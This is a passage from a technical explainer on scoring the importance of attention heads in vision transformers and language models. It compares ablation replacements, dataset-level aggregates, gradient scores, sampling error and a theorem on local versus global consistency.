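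The objection also partly applies to mean ablation. Head B writes only 2 or −2, so it never produces its average, 0. Resampling uses only real outputs, but it combines one head's output for a fence with 143 heads' outputs for a macaw. Li and Janson point out that the parts of a network are so closely tied that nearly any replacement creates a combination that never occurs naturally. They think the useful question is whether the replacement misleads the later layers, and many unnatural combinations may not.

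Switching off random components during training, a technique called dropout, would make zero a normal value for the model. Li and Janson agree that zero ablation would then measure lost information more accurately. But training with dropout produces a different model, which has learned to spread its computation over many components so that losing any of them matters less.

Setting a component to its mean doesn't always do less damage than zeroing it. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two methods in convolutional networks, an older type of image model, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Zeroing feature maps did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. Perhaps the units in these networks are often inactive, which would make zero an ordinary value for the later layers, but the comparison doesn't establish the reason.

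### How much the choice matters in practice

Direct comparisons in vision transformers are scarce. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, made one with ViT-Base and 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced single numbers in the head outputs, which they call neurons, instead of whole heads. The intact model classified 80.32% of the images correctly. With a random half of the neurons replaced, accuracy was:

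| Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero | 48.65% |
| Mean | 48.65% |
| Most common value | 47.72% |
| Output on an image of random pixels | 39.29% |

The first three figures are statistically indistinguishable, probably because most neurons have outputs centred on zero, so the mean and the most common value are close to zero too. The histograms Pochinkov and colleagues use to show this come from a language model, RoBERTa. The random choice of neurons affected the result more than the choice among these three replacement values. The random pixels did worse, but they are a more unusual source of replacement values than another photograph would be.

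This result suggests that heads like A are not typical in ViT-Base. It doesn't show that the heads would rank in the same order under each replacement. Replacing a random half of the neurons averages over thousands of them, so a few heads with large constant outputs could change rank without affecting the total much.

Experiments on language models have given mixed results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with means, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Both methods therefore show that these heads matter, but agreement is easiest to get for heads at the very top of a ranking. The versions of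 mean ablation tried in *Thinking Sparks!* often failed to distinguish clearly between groups of heads, and the paper used zeros for its main results.

Li and Janson compared how different ablation methods rank all 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small by importance. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". The reference ranking came from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, and so changes little besides the information the task needs. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

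The average loss was 0.0584 with zeros, 0.0559 with resampling, 0.0405 with means and 0.0035 with the optimal constants. The optimal constants were bound to have the lowest loss, but the gap is large. For the typical component, the optimal score was 11% of the zero-ablation score and 33% of the mean-ablation score. On this task, the older methods mostly measured damage done by the replacement rather than the loss of information. These figures can't be carried over directly to vision transformers, because the optimal score isn't a true measure of importance and photographs have no equivalent of the names exchanged in this task.

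Zeroing a component can also understate its role. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared zeroing with swapping in the output from a similar prompt, for the 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small. On factual questions, the first MLP ranked ninth of the 24 under zeroing and first under swapping. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in that MLP's output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th among the predicted words. The wrong output from the first MLP apparently does more damage than no output, so a ranking based on zeroing alone would miss how much task content that MLP carries. For some of the late MLPs, zeroing did more damage than swapping.

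## The importance of a head over a dataset

Scoring every head on every image gives a table called the score matrix. For 1,000 images and the 144 heads of ViT-Base, it has 1,000 rows and 144 columns, and the entry in row i and column h is the local score of head h on image i. A row shows which heads matter for one image. A head's global importance is a single number computed from the 1,000 entries in its column. The rule for computing it is called the aggregate, and different aggregates can rank the same heads differently.

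Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) point out in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* that most global importance scores are plain averages of scores on individual data points. They study a model's input features, such as the columns of a census table, but the arithmetic is the same for heads.

### Ways to summarise a column

Suppose a dataset has only five images, and removing head C or head D causes these probability drops:

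| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head C | 0.40 | −0.38 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Head D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The signed mean is 0.01 for C and 0.05 for D, which makes D five times as important. The mean absolute value is 0.162 for C and 0.05 for D, which makes C more than three times as important. The signed mean gives the average effect of deleting the head on the true class's probability, and C's large effects on the first two images nearly cancel. The mean absolute value measures how far the head moves that probability in either direction, so a head that always helps and a head that always hurts can get the same number. (With the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is never negative, the two aggregates coincide.)

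The median is 0.01 for C and 0.05 for D. The median is useful when a few extreme images would otherwise determine the result, but it hides heads that matter on only a minority of images. A head that is decisive on 40% of images and does nothing on the rest has a median of zero.

Another option is the share of images on which the head is among the k most important. This requires ranking the heads within each row, so a head's share depends on the other 143 heads as well as on its own column. The shares of all the heads add up to k. With k = 5, the average share is 5/144, or about 3.5%, and a head's share is only meaningful relative to that average. The result also depends on whether harmful effects count as important. With k = 1, head D ranks first on four of the five images by signed effect and on three by absolute size.

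### Accuracy and probability

The drop in accuracy is probably the easiest aggregate to explain to someone outside the field. It is the share of images the intact model classifies correctly minus the share it classifies correctly without the head. It is also a signed mean, but of a cruder score. Each image scores 1 if removing the head turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it does the reverse and 0 otherwise.

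A model might classify 1,000 images correctly, each with a probability of 0.95 for the true class. If removing one head lowers all of these probabilities to 0.60, the mean probability drop is 0.35, but the accuracy drop is zero because the true class still comes first on every image. On another 1,000 images, with only two classes, removing a head might lower the true class's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 on ten images and change nothing on the others. The mean probability drop would be only 0.0002, but accuracy would fall by one percentage point because the model would now get those ten images wrong.

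Accuracy is the natural measure for a system that acts only on the top prediction, but it poorly reflects how much a head contributes because it depends heavily on how many images lie close to a decision boundary.

A few images can dominate the mean change in the loss, because the usual loss, −ln of the true class's probability, has no upper limit. A single image whose true-class probability falls from 0.90 to 0.0001 adds about 9.1 to the total, about as much as 20 images that each fall from 0.95 to 0.60.

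A dataset-level figure may reveal little about a head. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a head in ViT-Base that attends to the corner of a chest X-ray, where hospitals stamp text, on 123 of 200 images. When they digitally painted over the text, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on those images and hardly changed on the rest. They also removed the head from a vision transformer fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays. The predicted label changed on ten of the 200 images, and the mean shift in confidence was −0.0098. Six of the ten were among the 123 images and four were among the other 77, so the head seemed to matter no more on images where it attended to the text.

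Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads carry the same information, so tests of the model's output can't detect the shortcut. They may be right, but painting over the text showed only that the text attracts this head's attention. It didn't show that the diagnosis depends on the text, and the classifier may make little use of the head's output. The effect on accuracy is also unclear, because the ten changed labels could be new errors, corrections or a mixture. Accuracy could have moved by up to five points in either direction.

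Some global scores are measured over the whole dataset rather than computed from a score matrix. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* ranks the 144 heads of a CLIP image encoder by how much removing each one changes recall, a measure of how often a search finds the right match. Removing a single harmful head raised mean recall by up to 1.2%. Whether a search succeeds depends on the other items in the collection, so an image has no score independent of that collection.

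### The cost, and a shortcut through gradients

Filling in the matrix takes 145,000 forward passes for 1,000 images, including the intact runs, and 7.25 million for the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. Storing the table of tokens at the start of each layer saves nearly half of the computation, because removing a head leaves the earlier layers unchanged and, on average, only 6.5 of the 12 layers have to run again. The matrix is small, and once it is stored, any aggregate can be computed from it without further runs.

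Michel and colleagues avoid the ablated runs by using the gradient score described earlier, the size of the derivative of the loss L with respect to a head's switch ξ. Their global score is its average over the dataset:

I(h) = E |∂L/∂ξₕ|,

where E is the average over examples. Each image needs only one forward and one backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so 1,000 images cost about as much as 3,000 forward passes instead of 145,000.

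The absolute value has to be taken on each image before averaging. Suppose the derivative is −0.4 on half of the images, where removing the head would raise the loss, and +0.4 on the other half, where removing it would lower the loss. The derivatives average to zero, so taking the absolute value after averaging would give zero instead of 0.4. Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take the absolute value first, because otherwise large effects in opposite directions cancel out.

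This is easy to get wrong in code. If all the images in a batch share one switch, the software returns the derivative of the batch's combined loss, in which positive and negative derivatives from different images have already cancelled. Each image needs its own switch, or the model has to process the images one at a time.

The drawback of I(h) is that harmful heads also get high scores. When Michel and colleagues removed the 96 encoder heads of an English-to-French translation model one at a time, only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. Pruning by I(h) would tend to keep heads like those four.

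Michel and colleagues also rescale the scores within each layer so that their squares sum to one. The highest-scoring head in a layer that hardly matters can then outrank a useful head in a layer where every head matters, so the rescaled scores are not estimates of how much the loss would change.

Even so, the gradient score worked better for pruning than the effects measured by removing each head alone. Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10%, lowest scores first, and could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT, another language model, before performance dropped noticeably. Perhaps the measured effects did worse because most were too small to distinguish from noise.

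Michel and colleagues also tested whether the same heads matter on different datasets. For both models, they repeated the single-head removals on texts from another domain, and the effects of removing a head on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5. The heads with the largest effects on one dataset tended to have the largest effects on the other, and the researchers called them "universally" important. This was an early result, from 2019, about language models, and "universally" is too strong even for those models. A correlation of 0.5 means that the effects on one dataset account for only a quarter of the variance in the effects on the other, although noise in both measurements would also lower the correlation.

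The score is still used, and later methods for pruning vision transformers build on the same idea. Książek and colleagues mention SAViT, which estimates the joint importance of connected parts of the network, and HEART-ViT, which adds second derivatives to account for curvature in the loss.

*Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for taking the absolute value. When several heads are removed together, the sum of their scores is an upper bound on the linear estimate of the rise in average loss. The bound is conservative because images on which removing a head would lower the loss are counted as if removing it would raise the loss.

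Choi and colleagues found that accuracy collapses once pruning by the gradient score passes a certain point. They added a second term to the score that favours heads with concentrated attention. When they removed 20% of the heads of ViT-Large, accuracy was about 50% higher, in relative terms, with the combined score than with the gradient score alone. Part of that advantage may come from tuning, since they chose the balance between the two terms separately for each task and pruning level.

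### Sampling error

A local score has no sampling error. With the model, the image and the replacement value fixed, running the ablation again gives the same number. A global score is an estimate, because the 1,000 images stand in for all the images the model might receive. If they are a random sample, the standard error of the mean is

s / √N,

where N is the number of images and s is the standard deviation of the head's column. With s = 0.10 and N = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.003. A head with a mean probability drop of 0.010 then has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.004 to 0.016. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many images.

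Measuring a change in accuracy requires a particularly large sample. In the chest X-ray experiment, where ten of 200 labels changed, the standard error of the accuracy change could be as high as 1.6 percentage points. Yang and colleagues averaged over random joint ablations partly because removing a single head often has an effect too small to measure reliably.

Comparing two heads by the differences between their scores on each image is better than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose a second head has a mean of 0.006. The intervals overlap, but if the image-by-image differences have a standard deviation of 0.04, their mean of 0.004 has a standard error of only 0.0013. The first head is then very likely more important on average. Both heads are scored on the same images, so taking the differences largely removes the effect of how sensitive each image is to ablation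 in general.

A full ranking is harder to establish, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. The top head also probably owes part of its position to luck, because sorting noisy estimates favours those that came out too high. Goldwasser and Hooker use a test that accounts for this. It checks whether the top-ranked item has a higher true mean than all the others, then whether the second has a higher true mean than those ranked below it, and so on until a check fails. The ranks confirmed before then are all correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A second version checks only whether the right items are in the top k, in any order. Both versions assume that the estimates are independent, which isn't true of heads scored on the same images, but Goldwasser and Hooker found that mild correlation caused no problems in their experiments.

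Choi and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this matters for pruning, again from a language model. They computed the gradient score from 32 examples and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. On QNLI, a question-answering task, the standard deviation of BERT's accuracy was 0.09 percentage points after removing 10% of the heads and 3.51 points after removing half. The least important heads are apparently easy to identify from a few examples, but the order in the middle of the ranking is less certain, and mistakes there lower accuracy more.

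The standard error measures only the uncertainty from sampling images at random. Li and colleagues deliberately included many classes that the model predicts badly, so an average over their images may be precise for that mixture but wrong for ImageNet as a whole, and adding more images from the same classes wouldn't correct this.

### CIGMA: scoring heads by their reliance on the background

The aggregate can also summarise something more specific than a head's effect on the prediction. In *CIGMA* (CVPR 2026), Maliha and Hougen look for heads that make a model rely on the background of an image instead of the object.

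They start with images the model classifies correctly and automatically divide each into foreground and background. An optimisation procedure searches for a small, smooth region that preserves the model's prediction when the image's average colour replaces everything else. The 35% of pixels with the highest values in the resulting mask become the foreground.

The background measure for image i, which Maliha and Hougen call BIG, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the background. They then set one head to zero, run the model on both versions of the image again and compute the same divergence. The head's score is the average reduction,

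CIGMA(h) = (1/N) Σᵢ (BIGᵢ − BIGᵢ without head h).

A head's importance score over a dataset is the signed mean of a column of changes in background reliance. A positive score means the model becomes less sensitive to the background without the head. Maliha and Hougen remove the 16 heads with the highest scores without retraining the model.

The method needs two ablated runs per head and image, plus about 250 steps to find each mask. For 144 heads, this takes 541 forward passes per image, almost four times as many as an ordinary score matrix requires. The mask steps also need backward passes.

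The abstract of *CIGMA* reports results for three models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which are datasets of small photographs. Accuracy rose by between 7.6 and 24.8 percentage points over the unmodified models, and background reliance fell by between 79.5% and 88.1%. Maliha and Hougen also tested one of the models on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. Average accuracy rose from 87.4% to 91.8%, and accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handled worst rose from 68.9% to 86.2%. On a test of recognising blond hair in portraits, accuracy for the worst group rose from 62.4% to 84.7%.

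These results are evidence that the chosen heads did harm on those datasets, but the score has weaknesses as a measure of background reliance. Since the mask keeps whatever preserves the intact model's prediction, "foreground" means the pixels that prediction depends on most. If a model recognises a water bird by the water, the mask may keep the water. A head can also score highly because removing it makes the model insensitive to everything. A model that gives the same answer for every picture has a background measure of zero, so Maliha and Hougen have to check accuracy as well. They also score only correctly classified images, which leaves out cases like the overskirt photograph, where the background caused the error.

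Removing all 16 heads supposedly raises accuracy by at least 7.6 points, but removing only the four in early layers, the eight in middle layers or the four in late layers lowered it by 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 points respectively. These results are hard to reconcile. The groups might interact strongly, or the smaller changes might have been measured against a different baseline.

These are probably heads of a vision transformer, but that is also not quite certain. The three models, InternVL2-26B, LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-1.5-13B, each combine an image encoder with a language model, and both parts contain attention heads. Maliha and Hougen refer to "vision-transformer attention heads", which suggests the encoder. But they score all the heads "in the backbone", and elsewhere they use "backbone" for the complete model.

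The ranking was stable. Maliha and Hougen computed it three times for each model, using a different random 40% of the correctly classified images each time. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.94 for InternVL2-26B, 0.92 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.93 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, and fewer than 9% of heads moved by more than five places. However, two such subsets share, on average, 40% of their images, so rankings from completely separate images would probably agree somewhat less.

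A stable ranking of this kind may not fit any single image. Suppose removing a head lowers the true class's probability by 0.30 on half of the images and raises it by 0.20 on the other half. The mean drop is 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error of the mean is 0.008 for 1,000 images and 0.0008 for 100,000. But the effect on each image still differs from the mean by 0.25, and on half of the images it has the opposite sign. Two large random subsets will give similar means for this head because both contain about the same mixture of images, even if the individual images differ greatly.

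## Why the two rankings disagree

The global ranking can contradict the local ones even though a head's signed mean is computed only from its scores on single images. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) defines global importance in the same way for a model's input variables, as the expected value of each variable's effect on a single case. Under this definition, a head that scores higher than another on every image also has the higher mean. But if the order of two heads varies from image to image, the mean depends on how large the differences are, and a large difference on one image can outweigh small differences in the other direction on nine others.

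Three new heads, again called A, B and C, will serve as the example throughout. Removing them causes these probability drops on ten images:

| | Image 1 | Images 2–5 | Images 6–10 | Signed mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Head B | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Head C | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

A has the highest signed mean, just ahead of B, but it doesn't have the largest effect on any image. Removing B changes the prediction most on image 1, and removing C changes it most on the other nine. C has the highest mean absolute value, three times A's.

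Part of the conflict comes from comparing signed averages with unsigned effects. On images 6 to 10, A has the highest signed score, because B barely helps there and C does harm. But a fourth head, D, with C's scores reversed (−0.30 on images 1 to 5 and 0.30 on the rest), would outscore A on those images. D's mean is also zero, so A would still have the highest signed mean of the four, without having the highest score on any single image, signed or unsigned. A head can do this by never scoring badly, but only among three or more heads, because with two, the one with the higher mean must score higher on at least one image.

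### Opposite effects cancel

C has a mean of zero because it helps on half of the images and does equal harm on the other half. To see how much of this is going on, one can split a head's scores into two positive numbers. Let G be the sum of its positive scores divided by the number of images, and H the sum of its negative scores, with the minus signs dropped, divided by the same number. Then

signed mean = G − H,  mean absolute value = G + H.

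For head A, G is 0.10 and H is 0, while for head C both are 0.15. A head can have a low signed mean because it does nothing or because it does a lot in both directions, and G and H together distinguish the two cases.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, combine the same information in a "cancellation ratio":

1 − |Σ sᵢ| / Σ |sᵢ|,

where sᵢ is the component's effect on example i. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely, so it is 0 for A and B and 1 for C. Kramár and colleagues computed it for language models of several sizes and report that effects cancel frequently across a set of prompts.

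Kramár and colleagues measure a component's importance in two ways. They define its true contribution as the absolute value of its mean effect, which is 0 for C. Their fast gradient-based estimate is instead the mean of the absolute effects, which would be 0.30 for C if the gradients were accurate. They take absolute values first in the estimate because gradients are imprecise, and errors could make a component look unimportant when its positive and negative effects nearly cancel. This is sensible for a search that must not miss any important component. But C's effects do cancel, so deleting C would leave the average probability of the true class unchanged.

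Absolute values keep C from disappearing, but they lose the direction of its effect. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) shows how much this can matter in language models that must infer a rule from examples in the prompt. The paper distinguishes "writers", heads that support the correct answer, from "cancellers", heads that suppress it. On tasks with hierarchical rules, ranking by the size of the ablation effect found 9 of 14 cancellers but only 1 of 27 writers. On tasks with modular rules, it found 16 of 27 writers but only 1 of 13 cancellers. Removing the cancellers improves accuracy on the hierarchical tasks, so reading that ranking as a list of heads the model needs would be badly wrong.

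Effects can also cancel within a single image. A head writes to 197 tokens, and its output might help the classification through the patches that show a bird and harm it through the patches that show the background. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes this problem in language models, where a component's scores at different positions in a text can have opposite signs and nearly cancel when summed. To measure the effect of this cancellation, the paper compares a ranking that takes absolute values at each position with one that sums over positions first. The gradient score of Michel and colleagues also sums over tokens before taking the absolute value, so it prevents cancellation between images but not within one.

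### Rare large effects

B has a different problem. Its scores are all positive, so taking absolute values changes nothing. Image 1 contributes 0.080 of B's mean of 0.098, and the other nine images together contribute 0.018. An effect of 0.80 on a tenth of the images adds as much to the mean as an effect of 0.08 on all of them.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which covers input features in models built from decision trees, says this conflates an effect's magnitude with its prevalence. It instead plots every local score as a dot, with one row per feature. In data on mortality risk, these plots revealed rare but large effects that a bar chart of average magnitudes would hide. The equivalent for heads is to plot each column of the score matrix. Head A would appear as a pile of dots at 0.10, and head B as a pile near zero with one dot far to the right.

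The standard deviation hints at this but doesn't identify the pattern. It is 0 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.30 for C, so B and C look similar, even though B has almost no effect, with a single exception, and C always has a large one. B's median is 0.02, which makes it look even less important than its mean does.

The order of A and B is also fragile. If B scored 0.03 instead of 0.02 on images 2 to 10, its mean would be 0.107 and it would overtake A. With ten images, the sampling error in B's mean is many times larger than the gap of 0.002, so ranking A above B means very little. The difference between the heads on image 1, 0.80 against 0.10, does not depend on which images were sampled.

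### Saturation

The same change inside the model can cost a lot of probability on one image and hardly any on another. With two classes, the probability of the true class is

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where z is the true class's logit minus the other one's. If removing a head lowers z by 1, an image that starts at z = 0 goes from 0.500 to 0.269, a drop of 0.231. An image that starts at z = 5 goes from 0.993 to 0.982, a drop of 0.011, or about a twentieth as much. The scale is just as flat at the bottom, where going from z = −5 to −6 costs only 0.004.

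Saturation doesn't reorder the heads within one image, provided the scores are signed. All the heads start from the same P, and a lower z always means a lower probability, so the head whose removal lowers z most also has the largest probability drop. (With 1,000 classes this is still true of the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). It isn't true of the true class's logit alone, because removing a head also changes the other 999 logits.)

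Saturation changes how much each image counts in the mean. Suppose removing head E lowers z by 1 on an uncertain image that starts at z = 0 and has no effect on a confident image that starts at z = 5. Removing head F has no effect on the uncertain image and lowers z by 2 on the confident one. The mean drop in z is 0.5 for E and 1 for F, so F looks twice as important. The mean drop in probability is 0.116 for E and 0.020 for F, so E looks more than five times as important. The two scales agree about which head matters more on each image, and only the global ranking is reversed.

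Ranking by absolute size is less robust, even for one image. At z = 5, removing a helpful head might lower z by 1, which lowers the probability by 0.011. Removing a harmful head might raise z by 2, which raises the probability by only 0.006 because it is already close to 1. The harmful head therefore has the larger effect in log-odds but the smaller effect in probability.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found even larger disagreements between scales. They used the Shapley value, a score that averages what a feature adds over all the orders in which the features could be added, to explain a simple model with two independent features. They computed scores for the model's log-odds, its probability and its yes-or-no decision. The three sets of scores could differ on which feature was most important and even on the sign of a feature's contribution.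 When both features have their average values, the log-odds scores are zero, but the probability and decision scores are positive whenever the model leans towards "yes" on average.

The sign disagreement doesn't carry over to leave-one-out scores. It arises because the Shapley value averages over possible values of the features that are still unknown, and averaging the outputs of a curved function gives a different result from applying the function to the average. Removing one head on one image involves only two probabilities, and the lower probability also has the lower log-odds. But Kumar and Chandran also found that the choice of scale affects global importance, and that does apply to heads, as E and F show.

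This could matter for the results of Li and colleagues, who used only the classes that the model predicts best or worst. Many of their images probably have predicted probabilities near 0 or 1, where even a large change in log-odds barely changes the probability, so the mean probability drop would depend mostly on the other images. Measuring the drop in log-odds would weight the images more evenly, but it would also count a change from 0.993 to 0.999 as large, though such a change rarely matters to users of the classifier.

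### What an image can and can't reorder

Cancellation, rare effects and saturation all involve scores that vary from image to image, but not all variation reorders the heads. A standard decomposition from statistics separates the kind that can from the kind that can't. It writes the score of head h on image i as

s(i, h) = μ + a(i) + b(h) + c(i, h).

Here μ is the average of the whole score matrix. The image effect a(i) is the average of row i minus μ, and the head effect b(h) is the average of column h minus μ. The interaction c(i, h) is what remains of the score after subtracting μ, a(i) and b(h).

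Subtracting the scores of two heads h and k on the same image gives

s(i, h) − s(i, k) = [b(h) − b(k)] + [c(i, h) − c(i, k)].

The overall average and the image effect drop out because they are the same for every head on a given image. Even if every removal does a lot of damage on an image, that alone doesn't change the order of the heads. Only the interactions can make the ranking for an image differ from the ranking by signed mean.

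In the example, μ is 0.066 and the head effects are 0.034 for A, 0.032 for B and −0.066 for C. On image 1, the interactions are −0.334 for A, 0.368 for B and −0.034 for C. B leads A by 0.70 on this image, with head effects contributing −0.002 and interactions 0.702. A ranking by signed means uses only the head effects, which account for 4.3% of the variance over the whole table. Image effects account for 42.2% and interactions for 53.5%.

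The equation implies that two heads swap places on an image when the interaction outweighs the gap between their means. A small interaction can reverse a gap of 0.002, but a head whose mean is far above the others can stay on top despite large interactions. A global ranking should therefore match single-image rankings least well in the middle, where many heads have nearly the same mean.

However, a large interaction doesn't always change the order of the heads. If two heads score 0.20 and 0.10 on one image and 0.02 and 0.01 on another, the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01. This gives interactions of size 0.0225, but the same head is ahead on both images. Saturation produces a lot of interaction that leaves the order unchanged, because it pushes all the scores on confident images towards zero. The interaction's share of the variance can therefore make the rankings look more different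 than they are.

Confusing the image effect with the interaction can lead to wrong conclusions about heads. In their tool, Li and colleagues plot the true class's probability after removing each head, P′, instead of the drop. This is harmless for a single image, since P is the same for all heads and the lowest P′ marks the largest drop. Across images, the spread of P′ also includes the spread of P, which doesn't depend on the removed head. Their plot of averages over 1,000 images has a very wide band around the curve. Li and colleagues attribute the band to their choice of classes, but it is mostly an image effect and is weak evidence of whether a head's importance varies. They also used P′ to map the images, which were arranged by the true class's probability as a result. Subtracting P or each row's average first would have shown more clearly which images depend on different heads.

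The decomposition needs no correction for noise if the replacement for the removed head is fixed, but if replacements are drawn at random, part of the apparent interaction is due to chance. The equation also applies only to the table it was computed from, so for a ranking by mean absolute value, the absolute values must be taken before the decomposition.

### A theorem about consistent scores

A better-designed score might not make the local and global results agree. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) proved in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* that no score can meet one particular set of plausible requirements. Their proof is about a model's input features, but it uses only the value of different subsets of features, so it also applies to attention heads.

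Let v(x, S) be a measure of how well the model does on image x with only the heads in the set S in place, and let v(X, S) be the same for the whole dataset X. A rule then turns these values into an importance score for each head. Harel and colleagues want the local and global results to be related in two ways:

- **Value consistency:** for every set S, v(X, S) is the average of v(x, S) over the images.
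- **Importance consistency:** a head's global importance is the average of its local importance over the images.

For example, if a model predicts whether people will repay a loan, it would be confusing for age to be crucial to the model in general but irrelevant to its prediction for every borrower.

The theorem also assumes that the global value is zero with nothing in place and that adding something never lowers it. This last assumption is called monotonicity. The remaining requirements come from earlier work on finding out which features carry information about the world:

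- **Marginal contribution:** a head's importance is at least its leave-one-out score.
- **Elimination:** leaving other heads out of the analysis altogether can't raise a head's importance. (The paper's formula says this, though its explanation in words has it the wrong way round.)
- **Minimalism:** the score is the smallest one that meets the previous two requirements.

Only one score meets these three, the largest contribution the head makes to any set of other heads:

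MCI(h) = max over S of [v(S with h) − v(S)].

Marginal contribution importance (MCI) uses the maximum so that duplicate heads are not scored as unimportant. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both have leave-one-out scores of zero. MCI gives each of them full credit because each is useful when the other is absent.

The theorem states that value consistency, importance consistency and the three MCI requirements can't all hold. The reason is that the maximum of an average isn't the average of the maxima. Harel and colleagues prove it with a small example, which looks like this for two images and two heads, P and Q:

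| Heads in place | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Q only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

On image 1, P adds nothing on its own but adds 1 when Q is present, so its MCI is 1. On image 2, P adds 1 on its own and nothing when Q is present, so its MCI is again 1. The average of the local scores is therefore 1. In the last column, however, P adds 0.5 whether Q is present or not, so its global score is 0.5. The maximum picks a different set of heads for each image, and no single set is that favourable on average. The same happens with Q, whose local scores of 2 and 1 average 1.5 while its global score is 1. (The paper gives 1.25 instead of 1.5 because of an arithmetic slip, but the contradiction remains.)

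Harel and colleagues also prove a longer version that allows separate rules for local and global importance. Separate rules don't avoid the contradiction, because their conditions force the two rules to agree when the dataset has only one possible input.

Signed leave-one-out scores escape the theorem. With F as the set of all heads, and the true class's probability as the value, the calculation takes one line:

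v(X, F) − v(X, F without h) = average of [v(x, F) − v(x, F without h)].

The left side is the head's effect on the dataset and the right side is its mean local score, so both kinds of consistency hold. (The value with no heads can be made zero by subtracting the probability the model gives with all heads removed, which cancels in the difference.) In the table, P's leave-one-out scores are 1 and 0, and their average of 0.5 matches the 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 from the last column. The Shapley value is also consistent because it is a sum of such differences with fixed weights.

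Leave-one-out scores violate the elimination requirement. On image 2, P scores 0 when Q is included in the analysis and 1 when Q is left out. This is a well-known weakness of removing one head at a time. Taking the maximum over sets of other heads fixes it, but the theorem shows that doing so gives up the agreement between local and global scores. The maximum would also be impractical to compute, since each of the 144 heads has 2¹⁴³ sets of other heads to try, or about 10⁴³.

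Absolute leave-one-out scores aren't consistent either. For C, the mean of the absolute local scores is 0.30, but the absolute effect of removing C on the dataset's average probability is 0. Kramár and colleagues use these two quantities side by side. The mean absolute value is a legitimate summary, but it isn't the effect of removing the head on any measure of average probability over the dataset.

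Consistency doesn't make the rankings agree. The signed scores of A, B and C meet both conditions, yet the signed mean puts A ahead of B even though B is far ahead on image 1. The loan example covers only one direction. If a head's score is zero on every image, its signed mean is also zero, so a head can't matter in general while mattering on no image. But the two conditions allow a head to matter on every image and still have a signed mean of zero, as C does.

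Monotonicity is the premise that fits heads worst. Harel and colleagues justify it by pointing out that extra features can't reduce the information available about the outcome. That is reasonable if one can fit the best possible model to each set of features. With heads, the rest of the trained model stays fixed, so it can't learn to ignore a head that makes its predictions worse.

*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* provides a direct test by removing single heads from a Chinese version of CLIP. The intact model had a mean recall of 79.9% on a validation set of about 1,000 image-text pairs. Removing any one of 63 of the 144 heads raised recall, while removing others lowered it by up to 3.7 points. For 25 of the 63, the rise was only 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. But removing all the apparently harmful heads together raised recall from 81.1% to 82.6% on a separate test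 set, so the model did do better with fewer heads. The method doesn't silence a head entirely, but restoring the heads still lowers performance.

The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover such models. Maxima and averages still conflict, since that follows from arithmetic, but the argument for using MCI is much weaker. MCI would also hide harm, because a head that lowers performance in the full model gets a positive score if adding it to at least one set of heads, however small, would improve performance.

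For single cases, Harel and colleagues don't assume monotonicity. In their example, a model predicts cancer partly from whether someone carries a lighter, which is informative because many people who carry one smoke. For someone who carries a lighter but doesn't smoke, the feature makes the prediction worse. Similarly, in the overskirt photograph, a head that is useful on other images draws attention to the fence.

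Amoukou and Brunel see negative local values as a weakness. They prefer global measures such as explained variance, which can't fall when variables are added, and they cite the view that importance should never be negative because information can't be. That is a good argument about information, but a leave-one-out score measures the effect of an intervention on a fixed model, and interventions can help or harm.

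### Measuring the disagreement

The simplest measure is a rank correlation between the order of the heads on one image and their global order. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)],

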